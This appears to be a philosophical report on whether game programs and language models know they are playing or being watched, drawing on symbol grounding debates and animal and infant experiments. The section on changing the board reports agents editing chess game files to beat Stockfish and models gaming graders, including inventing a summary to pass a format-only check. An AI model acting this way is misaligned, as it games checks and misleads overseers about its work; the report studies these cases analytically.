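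Giving KataGo a memory also wouldn't settle whether it sees Go as a game. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still searching for a weakness. A short routine could retrain KataGo on every game it lost without having any concept of a game. Lantz would presumably not accept such retraining as enough. For him, the people on the KataGo team show what playing looks like, because they notice the losses, care about them and decide to do something different.

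To distinguish blindness to the game from a gap in training, an experimenter would need a program that remembers its matches and can do more than choose moves, such as decline a match or ask for a check of the score. Suppose it loses ten games to an opponent whose moves look terrible. If it only gets better at the shapes it lost to, training on those shapes explains the improvement. If it also starts to discount its own 99% win estimates against this opponent, including on boards with unfamiliar shapes, it is using the fact that it has been losing.

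The experiment would also need a comparison, such as the same ten games presented as lessons in which the program is supposed to let a pupil win. A program that recognised the difference would have no reason to become suspicious after the lessons. Even a clear result would be evidence only that the program recognises the context and has some grasp of the stakes, not that it cares in Smith's sense.

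### Is winning enough?

A friend of Lantz's, also a game designer, thought the whole enquiry was misguided. The friend argued that an aeroplane flies although it doesn't flap its wings, and that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a brilliant chess player, "full stop". In the friend's view, the only way to measure brilliance at chess is by results.

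This is a reasonable account of the word "plays". Tournament organisers don't ask entrants why they accept the rules, and someone who loses to an engine has lost a game of chess. The account also avoids an awkward consequence of the stricter definitions, which is that only the person was playing in that game.

Lantz has two replies. The first is that the difference has practical effects, because the programs that can't see the game are the ones that keep losing to a silly trick. But this still judges programs by their results, so the friend can say that KataGo plays superbly against almost everyone and terribly against one strategy. The second reply is that there are measures other than results. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, has said that he finds classical chess "stressful and boring", and Lantz takes this as a sign that he isn't trapped inside the game. To be bored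 with chess, Carlsen has to be able to compare it with other things he might do. That seems right about seeing the game, but it doesn't show that Deep Blue wasn't playing, so the friend may well be right that it played even if Lantz is right that it didn't know it was in a game.

Measuring play by results works for Deep Blue partly because it could get results only by making legal moves. If a player can also change the board by other means, the measure needs an extra condition.

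### Changing the board instead of playing on it

In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, gave language-model agents the task of beating Stockfish, a very strong chess engine. These agents can operate a computer as well as write text. Morris (2025), in *Sore loser*, reported that some of the models cheated to win. In some runs, agents altered the files that held the game instead of finding better moves.

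In Suits's terms, these agents pursued the prelusory goal directly, using a more efficient means than the rules allow. Deep Blue never had such a means available. Suits called people who do this cheats. A cheat pursues the goal of a game but doesn't keep to its rules, while a trifler keeps to the rules but doesn't pursue the goal, and a spoilsport does neither. If only results count, a cheat who gets away with it has won. Anyone who denies that the altered board was a victory has to say that only results reached within the rules count, which makes regard for the rules part of playing.

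The agents also treated the chess game as one thing among others on a computer, something they could affect without making a move, which Lantz's card could never do. This is at least some evidence that they recognized the context, but they didn't keep the rules. The man playing patience does both. The agents are more like the child who slides a Go stone to where she wants it. A player that can step outside a game doesn't necessarily respect it, so Lantz's remedy for Go programs would not by itself produce the kind of players Suits and Haugeland had in mind.

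It is less clear that the agents saw themselves as playing a game and breaking its rules. Their task was to win, and they may have treated the chessboard as one more obstacle to completing it. If so, they were never playing the game, and "cheating" describes what they did only from our point of view.

One way to find out is to state the rule and see whether the behaviour stops. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) did something similar outside chess in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, building eight tasks in which a model could score well by doing something nobody wanted, such as recording an invalid sale to reach a quota. Every leading model they tested did this at least sometimes in most of the tasks. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise an article, but the file was empty. It read the scoring program, which checked only the format of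 the answers, and invented a summary in the right format.

Telling models not to exploit particular features of a task substantially reduced this behaviour but did not end it, so some of it probably came from a misunderstanding about what the task allowed. Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation for the rest, because those models had been given the rule. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models before and after training that rewards a model for reaching correct or highly rated answers. The later model in each pair exploited its tasks 32% to 170% more often. Training that rewards results may thus make a system better at reaching a goal but less inclined to stay within the permitted means.

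## How do symbols come to be about anything, and is that enough?

The agents that played Stockfish could write "I am playing chess", which AlphaGo and KataGo cannot do. Before treating such a sentence as evidence, we need some reason to think that "chess" in the output means chess, and doesn't merely look meaningful to human readers. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could have meanings that don't depend on a human interpreter, which he called the symbol grounding problem. In this report's terms, the problem is about referential grounding.

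### A dictionary and a room

Coelho Mollo and Millière retell Harnad's best-known illustration, in which someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of characters she looks up is defined only by more characters. She could eventually learn which strings go with which, but nothing in the dictionary would connect any of them to a horse. Harnad thought that programs which manipulate symbols by explicit rules were in the same position.

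Harnad's remedy was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. The word "apple" is directly grounded for someone who can recognise and handle apples. People can then learn other words from definitions, so someone who has grounded "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra" without seeing one. Harnad and his colleagues later estimated, from the structure of dictionaries, that around 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to learn all the others by definition. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only moves the problem, because it connects the word to an image or a set of features inside the same system without explaining what makes the image an image *of* apples.

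John Searle's Chinese room (1980) concerns understanding as well as reference. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in Chinese characters, he matches the shapes against the rules and passes other characters out, and his replies read like a native speaker's. The people outside call the incoming characters "questions" and the outgoing ones "answers", but the man doesn't know this. He understands no Chinese, and a computer following the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. The strongest reply is that the man, rulebook and notes together form a system that might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese. But this assumes that any understanding in his head would have to be his own,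 which defenders of the reply deny. The argument therefore leaves open whether a program could understand Chinese, though it describes someone who takes part in a conversation without knowing that it is one.

### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller devised a version for language models in "Climbing towards NLU" (natural language understanding), published in 2020. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in the other's place.

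The octopus handles small talk well, but then the islander asks how to build a catapult for coconuts or fight off a bear with some sticks. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus will fail here because it can't connect "coconut" or "stick" with any object, so it can't work out what would happen. Its earlier replies seemed to make sense only because the islander gave them meaning.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I. Each pair joins an expression from E with a communicative intent from I, which is whatever a speaker uses the expression to get across. To understand an expression is to recover that intent. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) summarises their argument that language models can't grasp meaning because they learn only from form, meaning the observable marks of language, and nothing can learn meaning from form alone.

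Bender and Koller's argument depends mostly on the claim that nothing can learn meaning from form alone. Their definition of meaning places intents outside the text, but a learner may still be able to infer them from it. People choose their words because of what they intend and what they see around them, so the words carry information about both, much as smoke carries information about fire. Bender and Koller need this information to be too thin for any learner to recover meaning from it, and they use the octopus thought experiment to persuade us that it is.

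The octopus story has not held up well as a prediction about behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. They also retold the story so that the islanders might never notice the switch. The octopus's messages may still seem meaningless in this version, but only intuition supports that view, because the octopus no longer makes mistakes.

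Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, had already objected that Bender and Koller's octopus has too little to learn from, since it overhears only two people. If it had also listened to web traffic on a transatlantic cable for 20 years, a sensible answer about the bear would no longer seem unrealistic. They also noted that the octopus joins the conversation because it is lonely. To do this, it must already have some concept of communication and want to take part, whereas a language model writes only when prompted.

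The fallacy in Sahlgren and Carlsson's title is treating understanding as a single thing. Someone who understands the word "door" may be able to use it in sentences, point to a door, or open one when asked. Suppose a person carrying something heavy walks up to a door, looks at you and calls out "door!" If you reply "yes, it is", you have understood the word but not the request. Sahlgren and Carlsson hold that language models acquire a structural understanding of how expressions combine and replace one another, and they see no theoretical reason to deny that this is real understanding. But they accept that a model trained only on text couldn't recognise a bear.

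They add that if understanding meant grasping intentions, a scripted program for booking restaurant tables would understand language better than a model that reads almost as well as a person, because the script sorts each reply into one of a few intents. This is a good argument against ranking all systems on one scale, but it doesn't answer Bender and Koller's narrower claim about what a text leaves out.

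### What a learner could recover from text

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized that claim in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Their learner never finds out what any expression stands for. It gets only assertions, pieces of text that give indirect clues to meaning. For example, the line of code "assert 2 + 3 == 5" shows that two expressions have the same value without showing what that value is. The learner can query any pair of expressions in any context. It must represent expressions so that the representations alone show whether two expressions have the same value. The researchers call this emulating the meaning.

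A language is strongly transparent if every expression *e* has the same value in all contexts where it can occur. In symbols, ⟦e|κ⟧ = ⟦e|κ′⟧ for any two such contexts κ and κ′, where ⟦e|κ⟧ is the value of *e* in κ. Simple arithmetic is strongly transparent. The learner can put all expressions in such a language in a fixed order and represent each one by the first expression that the assertions equate with it. "2 + 3", "10 / 2" and "5" all get the same representative, and the emulation succeeds.

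Most programming languages are not transparent, because the value of "x + 1" depends on what an earlier line assigned to x. So two expressions may have the same value in every context the learner has checked and different values in the next one. Merrill and colleagues showed that without transparency, no single procedure that stops after a finite number of questions can emulate every language. They conclude that assertions in code or natural language don't provide enough information to emulate meaning fully.

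*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) later tested this on actual models. The researchers trained networks of the same types as GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two early language models, on expressions from an artificial logical language. When the language was strongly transparent, the networks could consistently evaluate expressions and compare their values. Removing only the transparency substantially reduced their performance.

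Ordinary text doesn't meet the proof's assumptions. The learner in the proof can ask anything and always gets a correct answer, but people seldom write down that two phrases are equivalent, and some of what they write is false. Natural language is also far from transparent, with the indexicals that Perry discussed as the extreme case. But the negative result rules out only a perfect method for all languages, so a model could still be right about nearly everything people actually say.

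Even perfect emulation would not amount to reference. The learner who represents "2 + 3" by "5" has only matched one expression with another, like the reader of the Chinese dictionary. Number Scrabble raised the same difficulty, because every true statement about which numbers win together has a counterpart about squares on a grid. Something besides the pattern has to determine whether the statements are about numbers or squares.

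### Words with a history

One possible answer is that words are about things because of where the words came from. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Some ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same words. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved the theorem.

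Luke's word refers to Peano although he knows almost nothing about him. He has read only one sentence about Peano, which was wrong, and his one substantive belief about him is true of Gödel instead. According to externalism, a view that goes back to Putnam and Saul Kripke, the word refers to Peano because Luke learned it from a community whose use of it traces back to Peano. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, describes how such a chain of use could begin. Someone may name a thing that is present, or may use a description, as when an author decides to call whoever buys the first copy of her book "Alfred". Later speakers can pass the name on without knowing how it started.

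Putnam thought that speakers also rely on experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points to an elm and says "this is a beech", he has said something false, so his word must already refer to beeches. It does so because he defers to people who can tell the trees apart.

A language model's training text consists of words with histories of this kind. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore argue that a model's words may refer even though it has had no contact with apples or with Peano. In their view, whether they do depends on whether the model belongs to the speech community, and they do not claim to have a decisive argument that it does. They ask us to imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and has contact with the world only through text he reads and writes on a screen. If Izzy learned to write "Get me out of here!", most people would accept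 him into our speech community.

One could object that a speaker must intend to use a word as the community does. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the demanding form of this condition, on which the speaker means whatever fits his beliefs, because Luke's beliefs fit Gödel. They find a weaker form more plausible, on which the speaker needs only an implicit representation of himself as part of a speech community and an intention to follow its usage. Even a small child can have both. They leave open whether a language model has either.

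Their conclusion also concerns the model's words, and they set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. These are separate questions, because the word "chess" in a chess manual refers to chess even though the manual itself doesn't refer to anything.

### Roles and functions

In "Meaning without reference in large language models" (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, and that a language model can learn these relations from text. On this view, "chess" gets part of its meaning from its connections with "bishop", "opponent" and "checkmate".

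There is evidence that models pick up relational structure that matches the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour names with the numerical codes that screens use to display them, and that the model produced good codes for names it had not been shown. Other researchers compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 vision models trained only on images, and found that a simple mathematical transformation could map the vectors of one kind of model onto those of the other.

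Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think a matching structure is enough, because matches are too easy to find. Any number of coherent networks of concepts are possible, and something else must determine which one is about our world. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests the two approaches can be combined. On this account, if reference arises at all, it is because people's use of words to refer has left traces in the relations between words, which training turns into stable numerical relations inside the model.

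"The Vector Grounding Problem" first circulated in April 2023, and Coelho Mollo and Millière published the final version in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026. They distinguish five things people have called grounding.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and something in the world | "Dog" and dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word and representations from the senses or muscles | "Dog" and a mental image of a dog |
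| Relational | A word and other words | "Dog", "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations | Both speakers take "dog" to mean the same |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | "Dog" and a database of facts about dogs |

Communicative grounding is what the first section called conversational grounding. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021) complain in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* that computer scientists often use "grounding" to mean any link between text and data instead. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding connects representations to the world, because the other kinds connect them to more representations.

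They set two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, if only through a long chain of causes. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state because it carries that information, which gives it the function of doing so. The second condition makes error possible. Smoke carries information about fire but is never mistaken, whereas neurons in the visual cortex that have the function of detecting edges misrepresent the scene if they fire when no edge is present.

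Language models can meet the first condition through the people who wrote their training text. Similarly, most of us can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because others have told us about it. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In one common procedure, people rank a model's answers by standards such as truthfulness, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they ranked highly. Internal states that help to produce true answers persist because of the information they carry.

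More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text may be enough for reference in games. If the easiest way to predict the next move in a written record is to keep track of the board, training will select internal states that track it. The rules of the game then provide a standard of correctness that does not come from language. On this view, the states refer to pieces and positions in the small world of the game.

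A model's states can refer to things in the world without a camera or a robot body, and having one doesn't guarantee that they do. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that a model trained only to match images with captions meets the second condition. In another of their examples, a robot's language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a separate controller. The language model was not trained on the robot's successes and failures, so the body adds nothing to what the model's states refer to.

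Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, replies that the models get their connection with the world secondhand, from human raters. Cojocariu contrasts this with a frog, which goes hungry if it strikes at shadows instead of flies, so contact with flies shaped its detectors directly. The model's states were shaped by the approval of raters, who had the contact with the world themselves. The objection has some force, because training will favour a false answer if the raters believe it, so the states' function may be to please raters instead of to track facts. But philosophers have long raised the same question about the frog, whose detectors might have the function of tracking flies or just small dark moving things. If such doubts rule out reference for models, they may rule it out for frogs as well.

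Commenters on Coelho Mollo and Millière's own summary of the paper raised a different objection. Wolfgang Stegemann wrote that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more complicated causes change nothing in principle. Wojciech Kryszak added that engineers also select the settings of a simple automatic controller because they guide successful behaviour. The theory was never meant to explain understanding, so these comments don't refute it, but they suggest that even very simple systems may have content. If so, we can infer less from content about what a system knows.

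### Referring to chess and knowing that one is playing it

Even if at least one of these theories is right and "chess" in a model's output refers to chess, it doesn't follow that a model that writes "I am playing chess" knows it is playing.

The strong player who thinks he is guessing White's moves in a recorded game of Go is wrong about what he is doing, even though his word "Go" refers to Go whenever he talks about the game. The opposite mistake is also possible. A man who has mixed up the names "Go" and "gomoku" might say he is playing gomoku while he is playing Go. By Putnam's reasoning about elms and beeches, he has said something false, but he shows that he knows which game he is in by surrounding stones and ignoring rows of five.

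Externalism can't show that a system knows it is in a game or a conversation, because it lets words refer even when the speaker knows very little about what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen say that histories fix what words refer to "whether or not you know them". If people can refer to elms without being able to pick one out, a model can refer to chess without being able to tell a game of chess from an article about chess. Using the word "I" doesn't show this knowledge either, because by the usual rule "I" refers to whoever is speaking, whatever the speaker knows. When Perry looked at his reflection and said "he is making a mess", he too referred to himself, but he didn't realize it.

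The weaker condition on intentions comes closer, since a speaker who represents himself as part of a speech community has some grasp of his own situation. But he belongs to that community whether he is playing chess or reading a chess column aloud, so meeting the condition would not show which of these he took himself to be doing.

Conceptual roles have a similar limitation. The connections between "chess", "opponent" and "checkmate" are the same in a novel as in a match, so they can't show whether a match is under way. Some versions of the theory also include what leads a speaker to accept a sentence and what the speaker does as a result. On these versions, a system means what we mean by "I am playing chess now" only if it tends to accept the sentence during its own games, reject it otherwise, and act accordingly. This would remove the limitation by making the ability to recognize when one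 is playing part of the sentence's meaning. But we would then have to establish that the system had this ability before we could say what its sentence meant, so the sentence could no longer serve as evidence of the ability.

Harnad's demand for recognition looks more promising. A robot that can pick out chessboards among other boards has a limited form of context recognition, but it might respond in the same way to a set in a shop window, a game between strangers and a game it is playing itself. Bender and Koller also ask for more than reference, because a listener who recovers the intent behind "your move" has to work out what the speaker is doing. But they say a model can't learn to recover intents from text.

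The theory of functions also fails to explain how a program could know which game it is playing. If content depends on what training selected a state for, it can differ even between the identical programs that learned Number Scrabble and noughts and crosses. The fifth entry arguably represents the number 5 in one and the centre square in the other, although neither program can tell the two games apart. Coelho Mollo and Millière would probably accept this, since they say that neurons can represent edges without knowing anything about them.

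Even a detailed representation of a position can leave out the fact that people are playing. Kryszak imagines a chess-like game on a very large board in which White's pieces gradually form a heart, and suggests asking a language model how likely the players are to marry. He regards this as a test of abstraction. The model also could not answer the question just by tracking the positions of the pieces, because the heart is a message only if one person arranged it for another.

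The two conditions do show what would be needed, because they can apply to states other than the one for "chess". One state might carry the information that a game is under way, rather than a story about one. Another might carry the information that the model's own output will decide White's next move. If training had selected the first state for carrying that information, the model would represent its context, and if training had selected the second in the same way, the model would also represent its own part in the game.

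Ordinary text prediction gives some reason to expect a model to distinguish a game from writing about chess, since different words follow a list of moves than follow a chess column. It gives little reason to expect the model to distinguish playing White from completing the record of someone else's game, because the same move is the right continuation in both cases. Later training on the model's own actions could teach it this second distinction, but only if the training included cases in which a player should respond differently from an onlooker.

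An illegal move would be such a case. A player should object to it, someone annotating an old game should suspect a misprint, and a novelist might carry on with the scene. An experimenter could give a model the same moves as a game to play, an old game to annotate and a scene in a novel, without saying how to treat errors, and compare the responses. The word "chess" would refer to chess in all three, so reference could not explain any difference in the responses.

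## How is it tested whether animals and children know that they are playing or being watched?

Animals and infants cannot tell psychologists that they are playing or being watched, so experimenters have to find out from behaviour alone whether they recognise the situation. Similar behaviour can occur in different situations. A dog makes much the same movements when it bites in play as when it attacks, and a chimpanzee makes the same movements when it takes food whether or not a stronger one is looking. Disputes about how to tell whether an animal distinguishes such situations have led to unusually strict tests of context recognition.

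### "This is play"

*A Theory of Play and Fantasy* (Bateson, 1954) describes two young monkeys that the anthropologist Gregory Bateson saw at a zoo. Their movements resembled fighting, but any human observer could see that they weren't fighting, and the monkeys didn't treat it as a fight either. Bateson concluded that animals can play in this way only if they can exchange signals that carry the message "this is play". A playful nip stands for a bite, but not for what a bite would stand for, such as an attack. Bateson compared this message to the paradox of the Cretan who says that all Cretans are liars, because it partly denies what the nip appears to mean. He didn't think the paradox counted against his account, because mammals' thinking shouldn't be expected to meet logicians' standards.

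The essay doesn't explain how to check whether a particular animal is sending or receiving the message. In *The Communication of Play Intention*, Bekoff quotes a 1967 complaint that nobody had defined such communication precisely enough to recognize an example. Without a precise definition, it is easy to find too many examples. For instance, Bekoff and Allen quote Darwin's report that the naturalist Pierre Huber saw ants "pretending to bite each other, like so many puppies".

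Bekoff looked for evidence in the play bow, in which a dog crouches on its forelegs and keeps its hind legs standing. Dogs and their relatives bow almost exclusively in play, often to start a game but also in the middle of one. *Play Signals as Punctuation* (Bekoff, 1995) proposed that these later bows keep rough play from turning into a fight. If so, the bows should cluster around the actions that a partner is most likely to misread. The best candidate was a bite with rapid side-to-side shaking of the head, which these animals also use to fight and to kill prey.

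He analysed films and notes of ten adult dogs playing freely, and of four beagle puppies, four wolf pups and four coyote pups that played in pairs in a small arena. For each bow during play, he recorded what the bowing animal did immediately before and after.

| Position of the bow | Dogs | Wolves | Coyotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before a head-shaking bite | 43% | 38% | 48% |
| Just after a head-shaking bite | 31% | 41% | 44% |
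| Just before or after an ordinary bite, gentle mouthing or standing over the partner | 15% | 15% | 6% |

Bekoff also found that in all three species a larger share of head-shaking bites than of the other actions had a bow next to them, so these percentages are not high merely because such bites are common. The differences between species fit his proposal too. Coyote pups fight far more than dog or wolf pups, and they bowed more often around these bites. They also bowed more often after standing over a partner, which is usually an assertion of dominance in coyote pups but not in beagles or wolves of that age. One dominant coyote tried 40 times to get her brother to play a chasing game and succeeded only once, the one time she had bowed first.

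The samples were small, and the observations of the pups were not independent because the same pairs played every day. An earlier, smaller study by Bekoff found no pattern in when bows occurred during play. Byosiere, Espinoza and Smuts (2016) later found that adult pet dogs bowed mostly after a brief pause in play, which suggests that dogs use the bow more often to restart a game than to excuse a rough bite.

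On either account, bows are reasonable evidence that a dog distinguishes play from fighting. A dog that bowed whenever it shook another animal would also bow in fights, so something in the dog must differ between the two. That difference could be just a playful mood that makes both gentle bites and bows likely. The timing of the bows doesn't show that the dog expects its partner to misunderstand, or that it represents itself as one of two players. Bekoff suggested that a dog might interpret another's bow by drawing on its own experience of bowing. Counting bows can't test this idea, but experiments on what apes know about seeing have tested a similar one.

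### Does the other one see me?

In *What Young Chimpanzees Know about Seeing*, Povinelli and Eddy (1996) used begging to test whether chimpanzees know when a person can see them. A chimpanzee could hold out its hand to either of two people, only one of whom could see it. The chimpanzees begged from a person facing them rather than one whose back was turned. But when one person had a bucket over his head and the other didn't, they chose indiscriminately. In this experiment, they seemed to respond to the front of a body, whether or not the person could see.

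Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, suspected that the situation was the problem, because chimpanzees rarely get food from someone who offers it but constantly compete for it. The researchers placed a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room containing two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece, while a barrier hid the other from the dominant. The dominant would take whatever it could see, so the subordinate did best to go for the hidden piece. In the important trials, the subordinate got a small head start and had to choose before the dominant came in, so it couldn't just avoid the food its rival was walking towards. The study used ten chimpanzees, nine of them as subordinates, in 27 pairs. The subordinates went for the hidden piece much more often than the visible one.

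A follow-up tested whether chimpanzees also take account of what a rival saw earlier. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, hid one piece of food on the subordinate's side of a barrier, sometimes while the dominant watched and sometimes while its door was closed. The subordinate saw both where the food was hidden and whether the dominant was watching. Nine subordinates took part in 33 pairs, with 16 trials per pair. Eight of them got more food when the dominant hadn't watched, and the ninth got the same amount in both conditions. This difference is weak evidence on its own, because a rival that doesn't know where the food is will often fail to find it. But the subordinates also held back more often when the dominant had watched, and they had to decide before it entered the room.

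### A replication that failed

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, repeated the food competition with seven chimpanzees. They objected that Hare's team had relied on two experimenters agreeing about where a subordinate was heading, with no video to check their judgment. In their own trials, they recorded which piece of food the subordinate reached for first and which it ended up with.

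The subordinates got the hidden piece more often, but mainly because the dominant had already taken the visible piece. They didn't reach for the hidden piece first more often. In the first version with barriers, the subordinate reached more often for the hidden food in 4 pairs and for the visible food in 8, with no preference in 7. The researchers then tried a better barrier, and later a transparent door with a hole through which the subordinate could reach safely. Neither produced a reliable preference for hidden food.

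Some animals seemed to favour the food next to the barrier. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli suggested a simpler explanation, that low-ranking chimpanzees learn to feed along walls and other structures, away from the open ground where dominant animals take everything. To test this, the researchers turned the barrier sideways so that it stood beside the food but hid nothing. Five of the six subordinates now preferred the food next to it, compared with four when the barrier hid the food. These differences were too small to be reliable, and they largely disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment. Still, they don't support the idea that the animals cared what the barrier hid.

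The failed replication isn't conclusive either, because the two pieces of food were closer together and the room was smaller than in the original study. In *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, Braeuer, Call and Tomasello later found the preference for hidden food again, and reported that it depended critically on the space in which the animals competed. A subordinate may need enough room for its choice to make a difference.

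### Two explanations that always agree

Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued in 2003 and 2004 that even a perfectly reliable preference for hidden food would not show that a chimpanzee understands seeing or knowing, because it could be following a rule that involves neither. It could have learned from years of fights to leave food alone whenever there is a clear straight line between the food and a dominant animal's eyes. It would then choose the food behind the barrier. It could also pass the experiment with the closed door if the rule extended to lines that were clear when the food was put down.

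Josep Call and Michael Tomasello replied in 2008 that such rules may explain any one experiment, but that the results together are strong evidence that chimpanzees understand seeing. As evidence accumulates, an animal would need more and more separate rules to produce all the results. This argument works well against a list of unrelated habits, such as preferring faces to backs and walls to open ground, but less well against the rule about straight lines, which explains many of the results by itself.

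The difficulty resembles the one with Number Scrabble. In ordinary life, another animal sees the food exactly when the line from its eyes is clear, so "avoid what he can see" and "avoid what his eyes have a clear line to" always lead to the same choice. More experiments with barriers will not show which rule the animal follows. A test needs a case in which the two rules lead to different choices and the animal has learned no rule from its past for what to do.

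### The goggles test

Cecilia Heyes proposed such a case in 1998, and Povinelli and Vonk refined it. The animal tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that differ on the outside only in the colour of their rims. It can see through one pair but not the other. Then two people put the goggles on, and the animal may beg from one of them. It has never watched anyone wear them, so it can't have learned how people behave in either pair, and the mirrored lenses hide both people's eyes. To work out which person can see, the animal has to apply its own experience of the goggles to someone else.

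Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks ran a version with 18-month-old infants in 2008. One group tried an opaque blindfold, and the other tried a trick blindfold that looked the same but was transparent when worn. An adult then put on a blindfold and turned towards one of two objects. Over four trials, the infants gained a point each time they looked at the same object and lost one each time they looked at the other. The average score was 1.04 for infants who had tried the transparent blindfold and close to zero for those who had tried the opaque one. So infants who had tried the opaque blindfold no longer treated the adult's turned head as a look at something.

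In 2011, Atsushi Senju and colleagues combined the blindfolds with a false-belief test. Infants of the same age watched a blindfolded adult while a puppet removed an object. Only the infants who had experienced an opaque blindfold looked in anticipation at the place where the object had been, as if expecting the adult to search there.

The results for apes are more mixed. Vonk and Povinelli reported in 2011 that chimpanzees failed a version with buckets that had either opaque or see-through visors. In *The goggles experiment* (2015), Karg, Schmelz and colleagues followed the infant design closely with 25 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda, using face masks instead of blindfolds. In about 60% of trials, the chimpanzees looked where the masked person seemed to be looking, whether they had experienced the mask as opaque or see-through.

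The team then made the test competitive. A person sat opposite the chimpanzee with two boxes of food, and pulled the food away if she saw the chimpanzee reach in. One box had an opaque lid. The other had a lid made of fly screen, which the chimpanzee could see through while it was open. Once closed, both lids looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side, but the person could still see through the screen. A green frame marked the screen lid for half the chimpanzees and the opaque lid for the rest, so that the colour itself would not bias the results.

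The 18 chimpanzees that passed the training chose the box with the opaque lid about 56% of the time. This preference was small, but they showed none in a comparison where the person left the room before they chose between an opaque and a transparent lid. They also didn't improve over the trials, which suggests that they weren't learning from which box gave them food. Only six of them did better than chance both with the screen and in an easier version with a transparent lid, so the result is better evidence about the group than about any one animal.

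Karg and colleagues suggest several reasons why the apes succeeded only in the second experiment. Following a gaze may be too automatic to show what an ape has worked out, and the apes could tell the boxes apart by position as well as colour. The chimpanzee's role also differed, since it was an onlooker in the first experiment and a participant in the second, where its own hand might be seen. Perry's supermarket example suggests looking for self-location in cases like the second, but these two experiments differed in too many other ways to show it.

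Kano et al. (2019) recorded where apes looked, so the test did not rely on competition. Each ape first experienced a new barrier that was either opaque or see-through, though both kinds looked the same from a distance. The apes then watched a film in which an actor saw an object being hidden and went behind such a barrier, while someone else moved the object and then took it away. Only the apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque looked towards the place where the actor would mistakenly search.

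### What the apes may have learned

Some critics don't accept even a clear success as proof that apes understand seeing. Gergely Csibra pointed out in 1998 that seeing involves both a physical relation between eyes and an object and a resulting state of mind. An ape might learn from its own experience that the screen lets a line of sight through, then apply the old rule about clear lines without understanding anything about minds.

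Karg and colleagues reply that both lids looked opaque when the chimpanzee chose. To apply the rule, the chimpanzee would have had to imagine how the screen looked from the other side, and in children this ability goes along with understanding false beliefs. This means the simpler explanation assumes a more complex ability than it seemed to, but it doesn't refute that explanation.

The dispute matters a great deal for whether apes have a concept of mind, but less for context recognition, which requires only that an ape can tell whether it is being watched. An ape that imagines lines passing through a closed screen has done this in a case where being watched and not being watched look alike, however it represents the difference.

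### Taking the familiar cues away

In the goggles test, experimenters remove every surface cue that has accompanied the context in the past and check whether behaviour still follows the context. This method applies well beyond seeing. The subject must have some other way to find out which context it is in, or the test would be impossible to pass. The new cue should be arbitrary, its meaning should be reversed for half the subjects, and the subject shouldn't be able to learn the right answer from rewards during the test.

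Bekoff's study of bows doesn't meet this standard because his dogs had all the usual signs of play in front of them, including the partner's movements and the bow that had opened each session. Tests of whether children understand pictures also need to control for such signs, as do tests of language models, which may respond to the format of an exam question.

The rule is much harder to apply to a system trained on a large share of what people have written. Karg's chimpanzees spent their days in a forest, so the researchers could be fairly confident that none had watched someone look through a fly screen. Nobody can be as confident about which cues a language model has encountered, because its training text contains games, exams, rehearsals and real emergencies, along with many remarks about how to tell them apart. The text probably also describes the goggles test and gives the right answer.

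A model that receives only text also has less to rely on once the cues are gone. The chimpanzee knew what the closed lid no longer showed because it remembered looking through the screen, whereas the model has to get the equivalent information from text. An experimenter could write that moves marked with a blue dot go to a live opponent and moves marked with a red dot do not. But that sentence is also a familiar cue, because people in stories and manuals act appropriately after such announcements. The model could continue in the same way without representing that its own moves are the ones being sent.

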